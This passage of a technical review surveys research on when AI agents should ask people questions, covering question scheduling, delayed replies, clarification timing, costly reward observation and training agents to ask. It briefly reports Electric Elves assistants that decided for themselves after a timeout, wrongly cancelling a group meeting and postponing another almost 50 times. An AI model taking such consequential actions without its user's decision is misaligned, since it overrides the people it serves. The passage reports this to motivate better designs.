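If the agent has no work left, it should search first, because searching takes no time from other work and may make it unnecessary to interrupt the person. If it has one unit of work left, searching uses a period it could have spent working, whereas it can keep working while the person answers. Asking first is then slightly better overall, even though it raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75.

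The last row shows why an agent should be able to withdraw a question. In the second row, an agent that asks first will search if the person is unavailable, and withdraw the question if it finds the requirement. A withdrawn question still interrupts the person, but they don't have to answer it. Some interfaces treat a question as a handover, and the agent stops searching once it asks. Asking early would then mean giving up a promising search, so the agent should search first.

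These effects also appear in less simplified cases. When the agent could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88 percent of the settings Wang and colleagues examined. Allowing withdrawal lowered the expected cost in every setting and made the person answer more often in 19 to 40 percent of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

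### Several agents and one person

The person's attention becomes scarcer when several agents need it. Some workplaces already delegate whole tasks to agents routinely. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent Codex accounted for 99.8 percent of the output that the company's workers generated with Codex and ChatGPT by June 2026. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two Codex agents that work for the same person. One compiles daily sales figures and asks which time zone to use for the start and end of each day. The other is building a checkout page and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have stopped work until they get an answer.

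One solution is to give each question a score based on its own task and have the person answer the highest-scoring one. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh et al., 2021) uses such a score to assign human operators to robots that sometimes get stuck. The resulting policy was close to optimal in the paper's simulations.

Wang and colleagues prove that in their model, no method of scoring each task separately can always identify the best question. In their example, the person is always available and answers one question per period, and a single search shows whether the records contain the requirement.

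| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the answer is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

If there are only tasks A and B, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 rather than 6.135. If task C is added, the person should answer B first, for an expected total cost of 7.360 rather than 7.650. If the person starts with A, B's search will probably fail, and both B and C will need an answer. If the person starts with B, A's agent has a 75 percent chance of finding its own answer in the meantime, which would leave the person free to answer C. A and B are the same in both cases, so no score based on each task alone can give the right order both times.

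Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues randomly generated 3,942 suitable sets of three tasks. The third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0 percent of the sets and changed the best decision in 0.8 percent. A simple score can therefore work well in practice even though it is not always optimal.

### Putting a price on attention

The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' *Pairwise Coordination Policy* replaces it with problems that are small enough to solve exactly:

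1. For each task $i$, the policy computes $V_i$, the lowest expected cost if that task had the person to itself.
2. For each pair of tasks, it computes $V_{ij}$, the lowest expected cost if the two share the person.
3. It calculates the extra cost of sharing, $\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j$, which serves as a price for the person's attention.
4. In each period, it compares the possible combinations of questions, searches and work. It estimates the future cost of each by adding up the single-task costs and the prices for all pairs, then picks the cheapest combination.

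For example, suppose neither of two tasks can continue without requirements that only the person can supply, and the person is available half the time. Each period of delay loses 4 units of value on one task and 1 unit on the other. The person should answer the more urgent question first, so the other task waits two extra periods on average and loses 2 more units of value.

The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack a requirement. Once no search can succeed, it is within a factor of two of optimal. Wang and colleagues have no general guarantee for larger groups in which searches can still succeed, so they tested the policy on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks.

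| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Same method without prices | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

The pairwise policy costs 18 to 31 percent less than the three simple rules. Most of that saving comes from weighing searching against asking for each task, which brings the policy close to the optimum on average even without the prices. As more tasks competed for the same person, the average saving from the prices rose from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48.

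The policy also needs estimates of $p$, $\alpha$ and $a$. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong values, its average cost was within 0.74 percent of the optimum, but its worst-case cost was 10.3 percent above the optimum. When the estimate of the person's availability was 0.2 too low, the version without prices did better.

In another test, language-model agents had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery time. Each policy handled ten groups of four tasks in each of four settings. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2 percent less on average than the version without prices. The saving had a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points across groups, so ten groups give only a rough estimate. The model predicts a saving of 9.4 percent. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the two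 policies cost the same because both asked every question.

The agents in this test made no mistakes, which fits the model's assumption that every answer and successful search is correct. The model also doesn't let an agent guess, an option Wang and colleagues suggest adding. The report-writing agent could then build the fiscal report on its 60 percent belief and redo it if necessary. The researchers also point out that people often answer several questions in one sitting, while the person in their model answers at most one per period.

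### Waiting for a slow answer

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what can happen when an agent handles slow replies badly. The researchers' system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group a software assistant that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals. At first, an assistant that asked its user for a decision waited indefinitely for a reply, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had the assistants decide for themselves after five minutes. As a result, one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

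Scerri and colleagues address this by having the agent plan a sequence of steps in advance. An assistant might ask its user, postpone the meeting if there is no reply, and then make the decision itself. The planner values each sequence using the probability of a reply at each moment, the quality of the decision that the user or the assistant would make, and the harm done by keeping everyone waiting. Postponing the meeting is itself disruptive but gives the user more time, so the planner can choose one long postponement over dozens of short ones.

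The same reasoning can determine how long the agent should wait for a reply to its question about the quarterly report. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that the manager is at work, and a manager at work has a 0.5 probability of replying in any given hour. Each hour without a reply makes it more likely that the manager is away, just as a failed search makes it more likely that the records are no help. The probability of a reply in the next hour is therefore 0.25 at first, 0.167 after one hour without a reply and 0.10 after two. A truthful reply raises the expected value of the report from 6 to 10, a gain of 4, so the expected gain from waiting is $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ in the first hour, about 0.67 in the second and 0.4 in the third. If each hour of delay reduces the report's value by 0.5, the agent should wait two hours and then, if the manager still hasn't replied, build the fiscal report.

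This calculation assumes that the agent does nothing while it waits. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, a 2012 workshop paper, have the agent choose its question together with an interim policy $\pi$, which it follows until the answer arrives. If the agent is in state $s$ with belief $b$, the value of asking $q$ and following $\pi$ is

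$$Q_b(s,q,\pi) = -C(q) + r_q(s,\pi) + \sum_{s'} T_q(s' \mid s,\pi) \sum_{b'} H_q(b' \mid b)\, V^*_{b'}(s')$$

$C(q)$ is the question cost, and $r_q$ is the reward the agent expects to earn while waiting. $T_q$ gives the discounted probability that the agent will be in state $s'$ when the answer arrives, and accounts for how long replies usually take. $H_q$ is the probability that the answer will change the agent's belief to $b'$, and $V^*_{b'}(s')$ is the value of acting optimally from then on without further questions. The method is therefore myopic. It finds the best interim policy for each possible question, then picks the best pair of question and policy.

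Cohn and colleagues tested the method on an agent that assembles a machine from three components. Each component comes in three types, and the agent cannot change a component after installing it. The agent is unsure which types the user prefers. It can ask about one component, and the answer arrives two steps later. Asking carries no penalty, but each step before the machine is finished carries a penalty of 0.2.

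The agent that chose its question and interim policy together did best. It asked about a component it was unsure of and installed those it was more certain about while it waited. An agent that always waited for the answer did worst, worse even than one that never asked, because the delay outweighed the benefit of the answer. Another agent asked a question but kept to its original order of assembly. It did better than the agent that never asked, but sometimes had to skip the most useful question because it would have installed that component before the answer arrived.

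Here the agent has to work out which steps it can safely take before it gets an answer, whereas Wang and colleagues' model labels some work as independent from the start. If "quarter" could mean two different periods, a report-writing agent could load the sales data for every month in either period and wait for the manager's reply before calculating the totals.

### How long an answer stays useful

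If the agent goes ahead without an answer, some of its work may be wrong. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on the wrong table for a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. They measured how the value of such information changes during a run, using 84 task variants with missing details, four language models and more than 6,000 runs.

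The researchers supplied the missing information in a message after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the actions the model normally needed with complete instructions. The agents could not ask for it themselves, which separates the value of an answer from the agent's ability to notice that it needs one. For comparison, the agents also did each task in two other conditions, one with complete instructions from the start and one in which they never received the missing information.

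Gulati and colleagues expected the value to depend on how much of the work relied on the missing detail. If $C(t)$ is the share of the actions up to time $t$ that depend on it, they assume that

$$\text{VoI}(t) \le \text{VoI}(0)\,(1-C(t))$$

A missing goal, such as the required file format, can affect almost every step from the start. A missing input, such as the location of the data, affects fewer steps, and the agent may find it by exploring. If the agent learns late of a missing constraint, such as a rule that all figures must be in thousands, it may have to redo finished work.

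The table shows results from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real programs. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
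| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10 percent of the way through a run almost doubled the success rate, from 0.40 to 0.78. By 70 percent, learning it no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information stays useful until about halfway. The evidence for this is weak, because information given at 30 or 50 percent raised the success rate by only 0.03 over no information, or about one extra success in 28 cases.

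The paper's abstract states that any type of clarification in the second half of a run is worse than never asking, but its results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict this. Agents that learned a missing constraint 90 percent of the way through a run succeeded in 0.68 of cases, compared with 0.56 for those that never learned it. Late information about goals and inputs also helped. The clearest support for the claim comes from MCP-Atlas, where late information about inputs lowered the success rate from 0.33 to 0.25.

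The SWE-Bench Pro results may understate the effect of timing, however. Some of the tasks normally took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same point in those tasks. The groups were also small, with 21 to 31 cases in each row of the table. On a third set of tasks, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, success rates were too low to show a clear pattern, not exceeding 0.29 even with complete instructions.

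Agents also waste work when answers arrive late. When the answer came 90 percent of the way through a run on TheAgentCompany, 21.7 percent of the agent's earlier actions did not appear in runs with complete instructions. The share was 0 percent when the answer came 10 percent of the way through. Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits on wasted work, because an agent that explores a database before it knows which table to use may still learn something useful.

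*AM-Bench* (2026) also finds that the benefit depends on what is missing. It estimates that when goals are unclear or missing, giving agents the information they ask for would raise their average success rate by 15.3 percentage points, but they would still violate many constraints. An agent therefore has good reason to check the goal in its first few steps, but the evidence on when to ask about constraints is less consistent.

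### When agents choose to ask

To see when agents ask on their own, Gulati and colleagues ran 300 more sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks, 100 with each of three models. This time the agents could ask a simulated user, who supplied the missing information.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
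| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not given |

The instructions warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Gemini 3 Flash still never asked, and the other two models might have asked less often without the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 while asking fewer questions. Gulati and colleagues suggest that Claude's questions may have been better, but the models differ in many other ways.

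They also conclude that none of the models asks at the best time. The models asked their first questions long after the 10 percent point, which is when learning the goal helped most on MCP-Atlas. But on TheAgentCompany, learning the goal made no clear difference at any point, so asking earlier might not have improved these sessions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 real sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

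Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. In 32 percent of the cases where users interrupted it, they did so to supply missing technical context or corrections. The agent could probably have asked for some of this information earlier, although the data do not show how much.

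## Learning when each reward signal must be paid for

An agent may know exactly what it can do and still not know how good the results are. Suppose an agent prepares a sales summary every morning and can choose between two layouts. It learns how useful a summary was only if the manager takes a few minutes to rate it. In this setting, the agent sees the state of the world without penalty but incurs one each time it sees its reward. In some of the earlier models, the penalty was for seeing the state.

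### Active reinforcement learning

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that chooses at every step which action to take and whether to look at the reward. Each look has a fixed question cost $c > 0$. The agent earns the reward whether or not it looks, and tries to maximise its total reward minus the total cost of looking.

The simplest version is a bandit problem with $n$ rounds, in which the agent tries to minimise its expected regret:

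$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent looks in that round and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the old layout always earns 0.5 a day. The new one always earns 1 or always earns 0, with equal probability, and a rating costs 5. On the day the agent tries the new layout and asks for a rating, it expects to earn 0.5 before the cost of the rating, the same as with the old layout. Afterwards it uses whichever layout is better and earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ a day on average. The rating therefore adds an average of 0.25 for each later day, which exceeds its cost only if more than 20 days follow.

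Over 100 days, a look on the first day gains $99 \times 0.25 - 5 = 19.75$. A look on day 51 gains only 7.25, because the agent has fewer days left in which to use the answer. Krueger and colleagues argue that looking earlier is better in bandits generally, because a round without a look leaves the agent with the same information and less time to use it. The best strategy is therefore to look in every round up to some point and never after that.

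Similar arms are also harder to tell apart when observing each reward carries a fixed penalty $c$. In an ordinary bandit problem, trying the worse of two similar arms loses only the small difference between them. In the active version, each observation subtracts $c$ however similar the arms are. Worst-case regret over $n$ rounds grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$ instead of $n^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 464 instead of 100 over 10,000 rounds.

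### Rules of thumb for when to look

Real rewards vary from day to day, so one rating is rarely enough to tell which layout is better. An agent that considers only the value of its next rating will often stop asking too early, like the myopic agents described above. Exact planning is possible for simple bandits, but the number of beliefs to consider grows as $n^{2K}$ for $K$ arms and $n$ rounds. Two arms and 100 rounds give about 100 million beliefs, and six arms and 10,000 rounds give about $10^{48}$.

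Krueger and colleagues' *mind-changing cost heuristic* instead estimates how many looks in a row, $\hat m$, it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best one. The agent looks if

$$c\,\hat m < \alpha\,\widehat{\text{Regret}}$$

where the right-hand side is the regret it expects if it commits to its current favourite, multiplied by a setting $\alpha$. In the layout example, one look is enough, and committing to the old layout has an expected regret of 0.25 for each remaining day. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent looks if more than 20 days remain, which is almost exactly the right answer. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance depended less on the cost.

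In tasks with many steps, the agent also has to decide which rewards to look at. Some are irrelevant because the agent will receive them whatever it does. Every game of chess starts from the same board, for example, so a reward for being in that position cannot affect which move is best. Krueger and colleagues tested a rule that sets the number of looks at the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ to

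$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VoI}(s,a)}{c}$$

$E$ is the number of episodes left, VoI is the estimated gain per episode from knowing that reward, and $k$ controls how readily the agent looks. With $k = 1$, a gain of 0.25, 400 episodes left and a cost of 5, the agent would look 20 times.

This rule did best in a long corridor that splits only at the end, because it did not look at rewards the agent could not avoid. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it looked too often and did worse than a method that used simulations to pick a single number of looks for all states and actions. The rule also looked relatively little in early episodes, when the information would have been useful for longest. When the penalty for looking was high, an agent that never looked did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues say that these small tests do not rigorously show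 how good the methods are.

### Planning with tree search

Standard reinforcement learning methods can fail completely here. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, explain why three of them never pay for a look:

- Optimistic methods assume that uncertain rewards are high, then plan as if this were known to be true. An agent that thinks it knows the rewards has no reason to look at them.
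- Thompson sampling draws one possible world from the agent's belief and plans as if it were real, so it has the same problem.
- Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience. Taking an action and looking always earns $c$ less than taking the same action without looking, so the agent learns not to look.

Tree search can avoid this by simulating what the agent would do with the information. However, agents using an existing planner called BAMCP almost never looked at the reward. The simulated agents did not use what they learned from looking, so looking seemed worthless, and the real agent had nothing to learn from. Schulze and Evans's version, BAMCP++, has the simulated agent learn during each simulation and runs several simulations before judging whether a look is worthwhile.

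With two arms that gave a reward 20 and 80 percent of the time, BAMCP++ was close to optimal in runs of more than 15 rounds. It did worse in shorter runs, where observing a reward is worthwhile only if the agent makes no mistakes afterwards, but most of the futures it simulated contained mistakes.

The table compares its average total reward in larger tasks with that of the mind-changing heuristic and that of "First-N", which looks at each reward the first $N$ times. In the "fork" tasks, the agent makes one real choice per episode, either at the start or at the end.

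| Task | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

BAMCP++ did best on the random MDPs and in the shorter fork tasks, but fell behind First-N when there were 50 episodes. A longer run has far more possible futures, but the planner used no more simulations to cover them. First-N also had an advantage because the rewards in these tasks were about equally noisy, so one value of $N$ suited them all.

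### Rewards that may stay hidden

An agent cannot always buy a look whenever it wants one. The manager may be on holiday, or a sensor may cover only part of a building. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model such cases by adding a second process, the *monitor*, to the ordinary environment. The environment produces a reward $r^E$, and the monitor either shows it to the agent or returns the symbol $\bot$, meaning "not observed". The monitor has its own states, actions and reward $r^M$, which is often negative and so acts as a question cost. The agent acts on both processes at once and tries to maximise

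$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\left(r^E_t + r^M_t\right)\right]$$

Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which a single monitor action, "ask", always reveals the reward.

The sum includes every environment reward, even those the agent never sees. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but its task is the same because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present.

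Treating an unseen reward as zero therefore changes the task. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tested this with a simulated robot that earns 1 for watering a dry plant and can ask to see its reward, which deducts 0.2. If the robot counts unseen rewards as zero, watering a plant appears to earn 0.8 if it asks and nothing otherwise. This robot learned to ask at every step and never stopped. A robot that discarded all steps with unseen rewards learned to ask whenever it watered a plant. A third robot used the rewards it saw to train a model that predicted the rest, and it soon stopped asking while still watering the plants properly.

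### Why optimism fails

Optimism usually guides exploration well because the rewards an agent sees correct its estimates. The agent tries an option it believes to be good, and if the reward is disappointing, it lowers its estimate and tries something else. But if it never sees the reward, the estimate stays high.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent initially assumes that both coins are equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one without pushing the button. Because it doesn't see the coin's value, it never revises this assumption and keeps collecting the small coin forever.

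Parisi and colleagues solve this by separating exploration from reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each combined state of the environment and monitor. If the lowest count is too small compared with the logarithm of the number of steps so far, the agent goes to that state and tries that action. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently seems best. It learns a separate policy for reaching each state and action, which it can do without seeing any environment rewards. It therefore eventually pushes the button, even if doing so seems unattractive.

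The logarithm only doubles between 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps, so the agent spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy if it can get from any state to any other and can see each reward in at least some circumstances. The method does not suit worlds with irreversible mistakes, because the agent deliberately tries everything.

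They tested the method in small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor, including a button, experts who were not always available, and a monitor that hid half of the nonzero rewards at random. It was the only method that found the optimal policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs for every combination of grid world and monitor. The optimistic agent settled on a bad policy even when the monitor just hid rewards at random.

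### Rewards the agent can never see

Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does. Kazemipour and colleagues' agent assumes that any reward it has never seen is the lowest possible. Suppose one path leads to gold and another to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see which. It takes the gold, which is the best policy for the worst case but may mean giving up the treasure.

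Such pessimism could also stop the agent from discovering rewards that are merely hard to observe, so the agent uses some episodes only to try to observe new rewards. In practice, the number of these episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first upper limit on how long learning takes in a monitored MDP. With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the best worst-case policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The limit is also proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times as high for a monitor that works one time in 20 as for one that always works.

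The method did better than Parisi and colleagues' in 43 of 48 test problems and about as well in the other five. In another test, with a monitor that worked 5 percent of the time, the agent needed 30 percent fewer steps when told in advance how the monitor behaved.

An agent can sometimes do better than assume the worst about rewards it can't see, because they may resemble those it has seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering robot saw rewards only in the left half of a room, but learned to water plants almost equally well in both halves. It also generalized when it shouldn't have. When cacti were put in the right half, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants, because it never saw the penalty of 1 for watering a cactus.

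To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models on the visible rewards. The robot repeatedly drew ten of them and improved its policy for the one that predicted the worst result. In a test with unfamiliar plants, the ordinary robot watered one kind about four times per episode, though that figure is uncertain (95 percent range 0.8 to 8.0). The cautious robot watered that kind about a fifth as often, and it watered familiar plants slightly more than the ordinary robot did.

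### Dividing questions among situations

An agent with a fixed number of questions has to choose which situations to ask about, and a common approach is to ask where it is most uncertain. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the agent reviews each episode and requests feedback on the state-action pairs it is least sure about. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies selective labelling to language models during training.

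*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of choosing which states to label in a fixed set of recorded experience. No simple rule was best in every environment. In a grid with a cliff, labelling 30 percent of states at random led to an average return of −1,275, compared with −93 when states were chosen according to where the current policy went. In a world of two rooms, random labelling led to a return of 0.5 and the other rule to 0.1, because the recorded experience rarely included the important states between the rooms.

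They also searched for the best possible sets of labels. These sets tended to include states along the best route and, where chance could push the agent off course, states from which it could recover. The sets also included traps early on. This makes sense because the learning method can fill in missing rewards with zero, which makes an unlabelled trap look harmless.

In *Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an agent chooses questions by how much they help it compare policies. It starts with a fixed set of records and can ask a collaborator about any state at any stage of the task. The collaborator chooses an action using its own fixed policy, and a simulator returns the reward and the next state. In cancer treatment, for instance, the agent would specify a patient's condition, a model of physicians' decisions would choose the treatment, and a patient simulator would predict the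 outcome.

To show that a policy $\bar\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the agent has to show that no rival $\pi$ beats it by more than $\varepsilon$. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it needs

$$\sum_{h,s,a} \frac{\Gamma_{hsa}(\pi,\bar\pi)}{N_{hsa}} \le \left(\varepsilon - D(\pi,\bar\pi)\right)^2$$

$D$ is the true difference in value between $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$. $N_{hsa}$ is the number of observations of action $a$ in state $s$ at stage $h$, and $\Gamma_{hsa}$ measures how much the randomness in one such observation adds to the uncertainty of the comparison. Halving the margin on the right quadruples the number of observations the agent needs. The agent therefore asks most about close decisions and little about states where both policies do the same thing, even if it has hardly any data there.

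The agent works in rounds, halving its error tolerance each time. In each round, it discards policies that are clearly worse than the best one and plans its next questions to tell the rest apart. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stops after finitely many questions and returns a policy within the current tolerance. Under their assumptions, the main term in the number of questions nearly matches an approximate lower limit on how many the particular problem requires.

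Sometimes the agent can't reach the target accuracy, however many questions it asks. If the collaborator never chooses a certain treatment for some kind of patient, the agent can learn about that treatment only from its original records. Before each round, the agent therefore checks whether unlimited questions would be enough, and if not, it stops and returns its best policy with a weaker guarantee. In a five-stage task, the tolerance starts at 5 and reaches the researchers' target of 0.02 in the ninth round. An agent that had to stop in the sixth round could guarantee only that its policy was within about 0.16 of the best.

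In three simulations, an efficient version of the method needed about 10,000 questions to reach its target, while spreading questions evenly or favouring poorly covered states took 5 to 22 times as many. Zhang and colleagues also used laboratory data to choose between two drugs for each of six types of cancer. When they weighted the cancers by how common each is, more than half of the questions went to colorectal cancer, where 7 of 14 cell lines responded to one drug and 8 of 14 to the other. Lung cancer had the largest weight but received few questions, because one drug was clearly better. The efficient version needed about 6,000 questions, roughly a third as many as the alternatives.

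The proofs apply to a more careful version, which needed 16 to 44 times as many questions as the efficient one in the simulations. Both versions returned a policy within the target accuracy in every run that reached its stopping rule.

### Asking when progress stalls

A much simpler approach is to ask for help only when learning is going badly. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) does this with a method called SPARQ. The agent receives its ordinary reward without asking, but has a limited number of questions it can use to get corrections, in which the source chooses the next action. It asks if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps, provided it has questions left and has waited for a while since the last one.

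They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube over 50,000 steps.

| When the agent asks | Success rate | Share of question budget used | Return after question costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ asked half as many questions as an agent that always asked, but an agent that asked at random asked slightly fewer and earned slightly more reward. Muraleedharan and Anamika explain that the task was so simple that help was about equally useful at many moments. They still favour SPARQ because it spreads its questions more evenly over time, and they expect it to have a larger advantage in harder tasks, which they did not test. SPARQ's rule also does not account for how long the agent will use what it learns, so the agent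 can ask for help near the end of training, when it has little time left to benefit from the answer.

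## Training an agent to ask

SPARQ uses a hand-written rule to determine when the agent asks for help. Most language-model agents have no such rule, because the model that chooses their actions also decides whether to ask. A designer can influence that decision in three main ways: putting examples of good questions in the prompt, training the model to imitate recorded questions, or using reinforcement learning to reward good results.

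### Examples in the prompt

Prompting an agent to ask questions requires no training. For ALFWorld's household tasks, Chen and colleagues gave their agent two worked examples in which a person had written a reason before each question. Before asking where a notebook is, for instance, the person wrote that the task requires the notebook and that its location is unknown. The model then writes similar reasons before its own questions.

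Asking questions raised GPT-3.5's success rate by about 20 points and cut the number of physical actions it needed from an average of 13.1 to 6.3. These results do not show how much the written reasons helped, because the agent in the comparison could not ask questions.

Asking questions helped most when there were many possibilities to try. In one robot-arm task, GPT-4 had to place coloured blocks on matching bases without knowing which colour belonged where. With two bases, asking questions raised its success rate from 95 to 100 percent. With four bases, it raised the rate from 5 to 90 percent.

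These tasks nearly always contained something worth asking about, so they are a weak test of whether an agent can refrain from asking unnecessarily. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* tests this on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. Of these questions, 16 percent are ambiguous. When Qwen2.5-7B was prompted to ask before answering, it asked every time, and its answers were worse than when it never asked. When it was prompted to choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 33 percent of the ambiguous questions and 41 percent of the clear ones.

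### Imitating recorded questions

Examples take up space in the prompt, and a long task may leave room for only one. Chen and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned a model on recorded runs of an expert policy they designed by hand. They used 1,500 runs for one variant of ALFWorld and 500 for another. They inserted random wrong actions so the model could learn to recover from mistakes, but did not train it to copy those actions. They also trained it to answer questions such as whether it had already seen the notebook, since an agent that has seen it doesn't need to ask. The fine-tuned agent did better than the prompted one, especially when it had to do several tasks in the same room.

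Imitating people can teach an agent to ask the wrong questions. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) points out that people rarely ask what objects are next to them, because they recognise objects easily. A robot with poor vision may need this information to work out where it is.

Imitation may also fail to get a model to ask any questions. Before using reinforcement learning, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* fine-tuned its model on selected conversations that included clarification. The model's answers improved, but it asked no questions in the PACIFIC test.

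### Learning from outcomes

The framework of Nguyen and colleagues generalized the use of outcomes to train agents to ask questions. Earlier systems let an agent ask for its next action or for a subgoal. In this framework, the agent chooses among three kinds of information and learns from the results which one it needs.

The agent has two policies. The *execution policy*, which the researchers train beforehand, chooses physical actions. The *intention policy* decides at each step whether to use the execution policy, request information or stop. It has five options:

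| Option | What happens |
|---|---|
| Describe where I am | The assistant gives a fuller description of the agent's current state |
| Describe the goal | A fuller description replaces the agent's description of its current goal |
| Give me a subgoal | The assistant describes an intermediate goal, which the agent pursues first |
| Act | The execution policy takes the action it considers best |
| Done | The agent drops its current goal, and the task ends if this was the main goal |

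The agent keeps its unfinished goals in a *goal stack* and always pursues the one on top. Suppose it is looking for a rice cooker and gets stuck. It requests a subgoal, and the assistant tells it to find the statue in the hallway. The agent puts this subgoal on top of the stack. When it decides it has reached the statue, it removes the subgoal and returns to looking for the rice cooker.

The intention policy learns by reinforcement learning to minimise a total cost:

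$$\text{total cost} = \sum_t c(a_t) + d(s_{\text{end}}, g)$$

Here $c(a_t)$ is the cost of the request or physical action at step $t$, and $d(s_{\text{end}}, g)$ is the distance from where the agent stops to the main goal $g$. Nobody has to label individual questions as good or bad. A request is worthwhile if it is expected to reduce the remaining costs by more than its own cost.

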